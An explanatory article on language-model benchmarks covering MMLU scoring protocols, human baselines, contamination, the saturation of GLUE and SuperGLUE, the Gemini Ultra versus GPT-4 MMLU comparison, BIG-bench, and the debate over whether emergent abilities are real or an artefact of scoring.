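# Benchmark Saturation and Reliance on Leaderboards: MMLU, BIG-bench, HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard

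## What a benchmark score is, and the tests before 2020

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tasks are mostly questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark score or by user votes. Between 2020 and 2023, four projects became the usual way to compare language models: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors; HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford University; and the Open LLM Leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. By December 2026, leading developers had largely stopped reporting MMLU, Hugging Face had archived its leaderboard, and HELM was in maintenance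 mode.

The practice of testing different methods on the same data is decades older than language models. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces it to Bell Labs around 1960, where Highleyman and Kamentsky collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and put them on punch cards. Until then, character-recognition laboratories had tested their methods only on their own samples. One team had reported 78.4% accuracy, but the same method reached 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on their characters. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman mailed them out with a warning that the set was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard.

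### From one question to a score

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* includes an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option, A, names a type of transporter protein. Software called an evaluation harness turns the question into a prompt, which typically starts with a line naming the subject, followed by the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The harness takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer.

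Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.20 to A, 0.10 to C, 0.05 each to B and D, and 0.30 to an unrelated word. The model still earns the point, because the harness compares only the four letters. A model that has only learned to continue text may favor an unrelated word, since little in the prompt shows that a single letter should follow.

Few-shot prompting reduces that risk. The harness places a few solved examples before the test question, each with its options and correct letter, so the model is likely to answer with a letter too. The examples don't change the model's parameters. MMLU is usually run with five examples, a setting called "5-shot". In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of running the same tests on 26 small models and three larger ones, and found that 5-shot prompting was one of the few choices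 that were useful throughout.

Taking the most probable option as the answer is known as log-likelihood scoring. The logarithms matter when an option is longer than one token. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For a prompt x and an answer a with m tokens, the harness adds up the log probability of each token given everything before it:

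log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

No term in the sum can be above zero, so longer answers tend to lose to shorter ones. A harness can correct for this by dividing the sum by the answer's length, for instance in characters.

The alternative is to have the model write a reply. The harness picks a next token, adds it to the prompt, and repeats this until it has a full reply, which it compares with the correct letter. In the example above, if the harness always picks the most probable token, it gets the stray word and the model scores nothing. Generation is closer to what a user would see, but a model can lose a point because of the form of its reply. Log-likelihood scoring avoids that problem by limiting the choice to the listed options, though Hugging Face suspected that this helps weaker models too much. Log-likelihood scoring also doesn't let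 the model use chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it would write out before its answer.

The choice between scoring a model's probabilities and scoring the letter it generates often depends on whether evaluators can see the probabilities. Many companies that offer their models only through an online interface do not disclose them. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, gave this as the reason HELM had moved to generated letters.

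Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its accuracy can be averaged over all questions at once, or within each subject first and then across subjects. According to Biderman and colleagues, this choice shifts the results by several percentage points.

The format of the question can matter far more. Biderman and colleagues tested several models released between 2022 and 2024 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two formats and without solved examples. In one format the model saw only the question and the harness scored the full text of each answer, and in the other the prompt listed the options with letters. Listing the options raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would yield. Qian and colleagues found two setups, each built from commonly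 used choices, that ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely reverse order. Differences between harnesses also affect scores, and they caused a public dispute over the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023.

### Chance and human baselines

The chance baseline is the score expected from guessing at random: 25% with four options, 50% with two. Benchmarks that combine different kinds of task often use a normalised score, which puts chance at 0 and a perfect result at 100:

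normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

By this formula, 40% on a four-option test and 60% on a yes/no test both come to 20. When one answer is more common than the others, a program with no ability can beat random guessing by always giving that answer. Careful benchmark makers report that program's score as well.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test, and it is much harder to measure. The best-documented early example is the baseline for GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks from 2018. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired online crowdworkers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and had five of them label each of up to 500 test items. The majority vote counted as the human answer. The average score of 87.1 therefore reflects the combined answers of small groups with little training, and Nangia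 and Bowman called it a conservative estimate.

Their own results show how much scores depend on preparation. On a task that asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, Google's language model BERT beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and when it trained on only 1,000 it scored below the crowdworkers. On a test of grammatical judgement, crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. On the GLUE items where all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5, which suggests that unclear items and instructions had lowered the human scores.

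*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports further faults in SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. The human score for one task was based on 100 questions, about 3% of those the models had to answer. Workers on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some of the answer keys were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing one's hair with it is bad. A model trained on thousands of items from the same source can pick up quirks that a person couldn't learn from reading the passage. Most of these faults lower the human score, so a model that exceeds it has beaten a particular group of workers under particular conditions.

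### Why the questions must be new to the model

A test score matters mainly as an estimate of how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for that estimate to be reliable. The test questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from a single population of questions. There must also be enough of them. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way.

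The first condition dates back to work with Highleyman's characters. A researcher named Bledsoe trained a method on the handwriting of 40 of the 50 people and tested it on the other ten. Orr and Kang consider this the first documented split between training and test data. Without the split, a program that had only stored the characters would have seemed able to read.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Language models are especially prone to it because they train on text from the public web, where the tests also circulate. Orr and Kang mention a widely used training dataset that contained GLUE test examples. Gaming means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Developers can game a test without contamination, for instance by tuning a model to statistical patterns peculiar to one dataset.

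Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A clean test with a large sample can still lack it. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score by itself supports only a claim about performance on one kind of question, and that any wider claim, such as that a model understands language, needs further assumptions that must be stated and defended.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling may be below 100%, because a model loses points for correct answers wherever the answer key is wrong. In 2019, researchers judged saturation by the gap between the best model and the human baseline. They have since tried to measure it with an index.

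### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to favour models with general knowledge of language over programs built for a single task. They used nine existing datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. Developers adjusted their models on the training data that came with each task, ran them on the test questions and uploaded the answers to a website. The site scored the answers, partly against a key that had never been public, and ranked each model by the plain average of its nine task scores. Developers did not use few-shot prompting, which became common only after OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

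| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2018 | May 2019 |
| Tasks | 9 | 8 |
| Best score in the release paper | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| First model above it | MT-DNN, 87.6 | T5 + Meena, 90.2 |
| Date | June 6, 2019 | January 5, 2021 |

About 14 months after GLUE's release, Microsoft's MT-DNN passed the human baseline, which had been set by crowdworkers. Most of the final gain came from a single task, WNLI, which asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. For a year, hardly any model had beaten the 65.1% scored by always giving the more common answer. Microsoft's researchers devised a special method for the task and reached 89.0%. Since each task counts for a ninth of the average, that gain added about 2.7 points. Without it, MT-DNN would have scored roughly 84.9, still below the baseline. The method did make the model better at resolving pronouns,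 so it would be unfair to call this gaming, but the headline was about human performance in language understanding, which is much broader than one small test.

GLUE also included a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test phenomena such as negation and logical quantifiers. This set did not count towards the ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect and uninformed guessing scores about 0, people scored 0.80 on it and models 0.42, although the best model had already passed the human baseline on the main score. This is fairly direct evidence of weak construct validity.

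By July 2019 the top GLUE score was 88.4. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress and offered a harder replacement. They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and chose the rest from about 30 proposals, dropping those that a BERT model already did well. The new tasks included questions about whole paragraphs. They limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month to stop developers from fitting their models to the hidden answers by trial and error. Their best model scored 18 points below people, and they expected the gap to be hard to close.

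The gap closed in about 20 months. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on January 5, 2021, according to Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. A day later, Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 with several models combined and 89.9 with one. The single model therefore led people by a tenth of a point, while the small human samples alone leave an uncertainty of roughly half a point. Microsoft wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level, because people can apply what they know to a new task with little or no demonstration. By 2023 the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE, according to Declerck and colleagues.

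Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe how the field came to treat GLUE, which began as one research group's selection of available datasets, as a general marker of progress. After that, a higher average brought attention regardless of what had produced it, so developers had good reason to work on whichever task still held the average down. Biderman and colleagues add a commercial motive, because evaluation results also serve as advertisements to investors and customers. The models did improve a great deal between 2018 and 2021, but the average rose for several reasons at once, and nobody could tell from it how much each had contributed.

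Sam Bowman, who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, told the news site VentureBeat in *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that SuperGLUE could register little further progress and that no successor was on the way. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, suggested that harder tests might have to replace it. SuperGLUE's tasks were meant to be solvable by most college-educated English speakers, so they excluded material that called for specialist knowledge, such as medical notes or scientific papers, which limited how hard the test could be. A harder test could require specialist knowledge, and a broader one could cover so many subjects that a fix for one task would hardly change the average. MMLU, a test of that kind, had been public for four months by the time DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE.

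## 2020 to 2023: MMLU becomes the standard exam

GLUE and SuperGLUE came with training data for most tasks and tested skills that most adults have. By 2020 the largest language models had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a large part of the web, but neither benchmark measured what they had learned about subjects like law or chemistry. In September 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to test this knowledge. MMLU has no large training set. Evaluators give the exam to a finished model, assuming it has already learned the material from its training text.

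### What is in the exam

MMLU has 15,908 questions with four options each, in 57 subjects that run from abstract algebra to world religions. Undergraduate and graduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for real exams, such as the GRE, which American graduate schools use for admission, and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from university courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at several levels. For example, high school psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, while professional psychology has practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam.

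Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as solved examples and 1,540 questions for adjusting settings. The remaining 14,079 form the test, with at least 100 in every subject. The standard protocol is 5-shot with log-likelihood scoring. Every evaluator is supposed to use the same five examples for a subject so that different laboratories testing the same model get the same result.

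The published average gives every question equal weight, so a subject with 100 questions makes up 0.7% of the score. If an evaluator averages the 57 subject scores instead, the same subject makes up 1.8%. Not all developers have followed the original method. DeepMind, for example, described its scores as averages over the 57 tasks and printed them beside GPT-3's question-weighted figure. The difference in method mattered little in those early tables because the gaps between models were wide, but it can matter when two models are a point apart.

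### Recall and working out

One MMLU question on human sexuality asks when morning sickness is typically a problem during pregnancy. The options are the first trimester, the second, the third and the whole pregnancy, and the correct answer is the first trimester. The question requires no reasoning, and a training set with enough text about pregnancy will contain the answer many times.

A college biology question is quite different. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive allele, b, meaning that only people with two copies of this gene variant get it. What proportion of people carry b but are not expected to develop the cancer? The question states that the population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, which lets a student treat a person's two copies of the gene as independent draws from a common pool. If q is the share of b in that pool:

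q² = 1/400, so q = 1/20

carriers = 2 × q × (1 − q) = 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400

The wrong options are 1/400, 19/400 and 20/400, and a student who forgets the factor of two gets 19/400. Under the standard protocol, a model must give the letter of its answer immediately, without writing out these steps.

Many MMLU questions require both knowledge and reasoning. In one legal question, a salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives up to a house and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. Deciding whether he can recover damages means knowing the legal rule and applying it to these facts.

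In another subject, moral scenarios, the format makes the questions harder. One question describes someone who drives very fast on a racetrack and someone who drives very fast in the suburbs, and each option combines two verdicts, such as "Wrong, Not wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues found that this format substantially lowered the score of one of their models. The low scores on morality worried them, but the format may have caused some of the shortfall.

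### The first results and the expert estimate

| September 2020 | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, three smaller versions | 24.9% to 26.0% |
| Crowdworkers | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, largest version, 5-shot | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did no better than chance. The largest version, with 175 billion, scored about 37.7% without solved examples, about six points lower than with five. UnifiedQA had only 11 billion parameters but had been trained on other question-and-answer datasets, which evidently helped as much as size.

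GPT-3's score ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or mathematical and relied on calculation. It did better in college mathematics (35.0%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), the reverse of what one would expect from a student. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the model had learned facts more readily than procedures. In a small demonstration, GPT-3 correctly listed the order of operations in arithmetic when asked to continue a sentence about it, but answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

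GPT-3's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. It gave 23 as the number of chromosomes in a human body cell, with 97.5% confidence, when the correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs. When the prompt included no solved examples, its average confidence in some subjects differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

MMLU's human scores need more care than they usually got. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with no special knowledge scored 34.5%. GLUE had used crowdworkers as its human baseline, and by that standard GPT-3 was already above the human level on the day MMLU appeared. Crowdworkers were clearly the wrong comparison for a test of professional knowledge, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimated what experts would score. They looked for the 95th-percentile score on each exam the questions came from, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam, and made what they called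 an educated guess where they could not find one. The average was 89.8%.

This number is an estimate of how an imaginary panel would score, with a very strong candidate in each of the 57 subjects. No group of experts took MMLU to produce it, and no single person would come near it across the whole exam. Because the average is partly guessed, it is less precise than its decimal place suggests. For three years this made little practical difference, because every model scored well below that number.

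Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would close the gap. When they trained a small model further on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases, its score in professional law rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%. They also expected a shortage of text on specialized subjects.

### From one paper to every model release

The next three years went against that doubt. The scores below are all 5-shot, as the developers or their competitors reported them.

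| Date | Model | Developer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 43.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 67.6% |
| 2022 | U-PaLM | Google | 70.7% |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Google | 75.2% |
| February 2023 | LLaMA-65B | Meta | 63.4% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 86.4% |

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and tested it on 152 tasks, 57 of them from MMLU. They compared its average MMLU score with those of other models and with forecasts. Earlier that year, 73 people in a forecasting competition had predicted the best MMLU score, and their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher passed the 2022 figure six months early. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Chinchilla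 passed the 2023 figure fifteen months early and scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law.

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, but DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text with the same amount of computation, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU than Gopher. Meta's results with LLaMA also suggest that training text affects the score. LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla on nearly all the common-sense tests that Meta reported, but on MMLU it trailed both Chinchilla and PaLM, the Google model behind U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, by a few points. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a lack of books may have been the cause, because Meta used 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the other developers used up to two terabytes of books. Meta did not test this by training a second model with more books. After some further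 training on instructions, LLaMA-65B reached 68.9%.

Much of the rise before GPT-4 seems to have come from knowledge. Within the Gopher family, larger models improved most in subjects such as medicine and the humanities and much less in mathematics and logic, and in high school mathematics Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and scored lower in only four of the 57 subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Three of those depend heavily on reasoning, a pattern the average alone does not show.

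*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists MMLU first in its table of academic benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and 75.2% for Flan-PaLM, which had the best earlier result from any laboratory. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on machine-translated versions of the questions. In 24 of the 26 languages, it scored higher than the best earlier models had in English.

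By the end of 2023, a new model without an MMLU score would have been unusual. Google's main table of text benchmarks for its Gemini models compared nine models on nine tests. Only MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a score for every model. Stanford CRFM observed in 2024 that developers reported MMLU scores for virtually all language models.

### Why it spread

Part of MMLU's appeal was its single score, which people without technical training think they understand. Most readers have taken exams, so "86% across 57 subjects" needs little explanation. GLUE also gave a single score, but it averaged only nine tasks. Microsoft's special method for one GLUE task had added 2.7 points to that average. An equal improvement in one of MMLU's 57 subjects would add about 0.4 points, so developers had much less to gain from a trick that worked on a single subject.

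MMLU was also easy to run. With GLUE, developers had to submit their answers to a website, but Hendrycks and colleagues put MMLU's questions, answers and code online. They chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade. An evaluator runs the model once on each prompt and compares its probabilities for the four answer choices, which requires no human graders or training run.

Because the answers were online, they could end up in training data. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorized the test. A model trained on a question should predict its wording unusually well, so they checked whether GPT-3 scored higher in the subjects whose questions it predicted best. It did not, and the correlation was −0.56 when the prompt included solved examples. The check is fairly weak because it compares whole subjects and could miss memorized questions scattered among them.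 It also could not cover later models, which were trained on web pages from after MMLU's release. In 2022, DeepMind nevertheless treated leakage as less of a concern for MMLU than for its language-modelling benchmarks.

Finally, MMLU left models a lot of room to improve. GPT-3 scored 46 points below the expert estimate, while SuperGLUE had almost no room left. Models could improve substantially every year and MMLU would still register the gains. The room was somewhat smaller than people thought because some of the answer keys are wrong, a fault that later led to a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. GPT-4 closed most of the gap. After March 2023 the best published score was 3.4 points below the expert estimate, and any company that made up the difference could announce that its model had matched human experts.

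### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of a new family of models. *Gemini* (2023) presented it as the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. Ultra scored 90.04%, and Google gave the previous best as 86.4%.

The 86.4% was GPT-4's 5-shot score from March. Google obtained Ultra's score with a different procedure, which it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each question, the model wrote 32 chains of thought, each ending in an answer, with tokens drawn partly at random so that the chains differed. If enough of the answers agreed, the harness took the majority answer. Otherwise, it used the greedy answer, the one the model rates most likely when it responds without a chain of thought. Google used the validation questions to set the required level of agreement for each model.

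Over the whole test this comes to about 450,000 written chains, where the original protocol needs 14,079 single letters.

Google did publish the other results. Its main table lists both models' scores under the 5-shot protocol and the new one, and an appendix gives two more variants.

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
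| Majority of 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| 32 chains with uncertainty routing | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.75 |

GPT-4 leads in three of the four rows. The headline comparison used Ultra's score from the bottom row and GPT-4's from the top row, giving Ultra a 3.6-point lead that appears in no single row. Stanford CRFM later cited Google's launch post as an example of the non-standard prompting that made MMLU scores hard to compare.

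Google's method has some merit. A 5-shot test allows no written reasoning, so its score can understate what a model can do on a problem like the one about the recessive allele. Ultra did produce its right answers after 32 attempts, and anyone willing to pay for that many attempts could have had them too. Google also used the same procedure on GPT-4, with a threshold chosen for that model, and Ultra still scored higher.

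But Google devised the procedure and said it featured it because Ultra scored highest that way. A majority vote raised Ultra's score by one point over its immediate (greedy) answers, and routing added another five. Routing and voting can give different answers only where the chains disagreed too much, so on those questions Ultra's immediate answers must have included about 700 more correct ones than the majority votes did. Routing added nothing to GPT-4's majority-vote score. Google's explanation was that inconsistent chains of thought can make a model's answers worse, which fits Ultra's result but doesn't explain why GPT-4 was different.

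It is hard to tell from these figures whether Ultra or GPT-4 is better at MMLU. Changing the protocol moved Ultra's score by as much as 6.3 points, while the two models were never more than 2.8 points apart under the same protocol. GPT-4's score without chains of thought also differs by 2.2 points between the first two rows. OpenAI tested the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, whereas Google ran its tests through OpenAI's public interface in November 2023.

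The claim about human experts is even weaker. Ultra beat the estimate of 89.8% by about a quarter of a point, which is less than the 95% margin of error of half a point either way at that score on 14,079 questions. The estimate itself is partly guesswork, and Ultra fell six points short of it under the 5-shot protocol.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded with its own protocol. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* describes how the company's researchers raised GPT-4's MMLU score without changing the model. They started with Medprompt, a prompting method they had developed for medical questions, which combines the results of several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. They then raised the score to 90.10% by adding simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the results, based partly on the model's confidence in each candidate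 answer. The work took a couple of days, and people were discussing the result online by December 12, the date of a post quoted by DailyAI. Microsoft called the 90.10% score the highest ever achieved on MMLU. It was 0.06 points above Ultra's, or about eight questions out of 14,079.

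## 2022: BIG-bench and the attempt to test everything

MMLU tests every subject with the same kind of multiple-choice question and gives little sign of whether a model can unscramble a word, find a checkmate or guess a film from a row of emoji. BIG-bench, released in June 2022, was meant to cover as many such abilities as possible. Its full name, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, refers to the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for testing machines through conversation. The benchmark had 204 tasks, and its paper had 444 authors from 132 institutions, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022).

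### Tasks from hundreds of contributors

In January 2021, Google set up a public repository for the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Researchers submitted tasks there, and each task went through a review and a meta-review. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* mentions ten selection criteria, including that a task had to be new and that the models of the time could not fully solve it. The benchmark includes Sudoku, chess problems, Swahili proverbs, questions in Persian, tests of social bias and a few tasks about fables and other stories.

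Tasks come in two formats. A JSON task is a plain text file that lists inputs and their correct outputs, called targets. For word unscrambling, an input might be "plepa" and the target "apple", and the harness compares the model's output with the target. A programmatic task is a small Python program that can question the model repeatedly, as in a game of twenty questions. It calculates a score from the text the model generates or the probabilities the model assigns.

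According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a team of experts also did the tasks to check that the problems made sense and to provide a human baseline. Some tasks had no human score, and the researchers who later made a selection from BIG-bench had to drop them. Those researchers compared models with the average rater, a lower standard than MMLU's estimate for 95th-percentile experts.

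Running all 204 tasks takes a long time, so the organizers also chose BIG-bench Lite, a small subset meant to represent the whole. Because the tasks were public, they added a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that should appear in every file containing test material. Developers can search their training text for the string and discard any document that contains it. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) compares the string to EICAR, a harmless file that every antivirus program should flag. The method works only if developers filter their data, and it misses any copy of a question posted without the string.

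### What the first results showed

The organizers tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, but even the best scored well below the human raters. Different types of model performed similarly, though sparse models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, had some advantage.

Larger models were also better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. This was encouraging because GPT-3 had been poorly calibrated on MMLU. Social bias, however, often grew with size when the context was broad or ambiguous. It could shrink when the context was clear, and the organizers could steer it with the wording of the prompt.

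The result that attracted most attention concerned the shape of the curves. On some tasks, scores rose steadily as models grew. On others they stayed near zero, or near chance, through several sizes and then shot up. The organizers measured this with a score they called breakthroughness, described in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give the formula for a series of models ordered by size:

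score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighboring sizes)

The sign is negative if the model with the highest result is smaller than the model with the lowest. Suppose five models have results of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 30. The steps are 1, 0, 1 and 28, the median of their squares is 1, and the score is 30. If the results are instead 0, 7.5, 15, 22.5 and 30, every step is 7.5 and the score is 4, although the total gain is the same.

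### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One of their examples was a BIG-bench arithmetic task with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero in its smaller versions and jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumped similarly at 68 billion. The paper also included MMLU as an example, since the smaller versions of GPT-3 had done no better than guessing.

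Two members of the team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand:

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 |
| Near chance, then a clear rise | 67 |
| No model above chance | 45 |
| Other | 40 |

The "other" group includes tasks with too few questions to judge and five tasks, most of them tests of social bias, on which larger models did worse. The sorting depended on a judgement about what counts as near chance, and others judged this differently. The BIG-bench organizers had singled out a task about the periodic table for its sudden rise, but Wei and Tay's team classified it as improving steadily.

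Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Better training data may explain this, though nobody had trained the models needed to check.

If abilities can appear without warning, tests on today's models are of little use in predicting what next year's models will do, including whether they will have dangerous capabilities. The dispute that followed therefore mattered outside the study of benchmarks.

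### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of each other. Under exact-match scoring, the model gets credit only if every token is right:

accuracy ≈ p^L

A model that gets 80% of tokens right will get a whole ten-token answer right 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and one that gets 95% right will do so 59.9% of the time. Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that need correcting, which is roughly L × (1 − p) for an answer of L tokens and a per-token accuracy of p.

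| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% removes two errors from each answer but adds less than three points to exact-match accuracy. Raising it from 80% to 95% removes one and a half errors and adds 49 points. A graph of the middle column is therefore flat and then climbs steeply, while the right-hand column changes evenly. Small tests make the flat part look even flatter. On 100 questions, a model with 50% per-token accuracy would most likely get none right, and a reader would conclude that it can't do the task.

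Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are not really independent, so they checked the idea on actual models. They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump on the longer answers, but the improvement was smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

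"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published results for BIG-bench. Of 39 metrics used in BIG-bench tasks, two accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match and multiple-choice grade, the all-or-nothing log-likelihood scoring that MMLU also uses. LaMDA's outputs were public, so the paper could rescore some of the model's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. With this metric, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. The paper also produced a jump on purpose, using small image-reconstruction networks. Their error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but when only images with an error below a fixed threshold were counted, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

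The 92% figure is hard to interpret because Schaeffer and colleagues did not report what share of all BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most jumps would have appeared there anyway. They also warned that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some jumps would occur by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although their figures multiply to 88,000. They claimed only that the reported emergent abilities were probably an effect of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible.

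### The reply

Jason Wei, the lead author of the emergence paper, answered this and other objections in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post on a personal blog. Wei accepted that some jumps vanish under a softer metric but argued that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not much use, even though 37 is closer than −2.591. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether anything sudden happens inside the model.

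Wei has more direct evidence from a task of writing English in phonetic symbols, where the curve bends sharply even when it plots the model's loss, a continuous measure of how much probability the model gives the correct answer. Jumps also remained on three BIG-bench tasks under metrics that give partial credit, including one called ROUGE. But Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which a common version of ROUGE dropped steeply after a small rise in errors per token, so a jump under that metric doesn't rule out their explanation.

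The mirage argument is harder to apply to the multiple-choice tasks, because the answer is a single choice and there is no long chain of token probabilities to multiply. A model gets no credit for raising the probability of the correct option from 10% to 24% if another option is still ahead, and full credit once the correct one overtakes it. The result on one question therefore changes abruptly, but a benchmark score averages many questions and will jump only if many of them reach that point at about the same model size.

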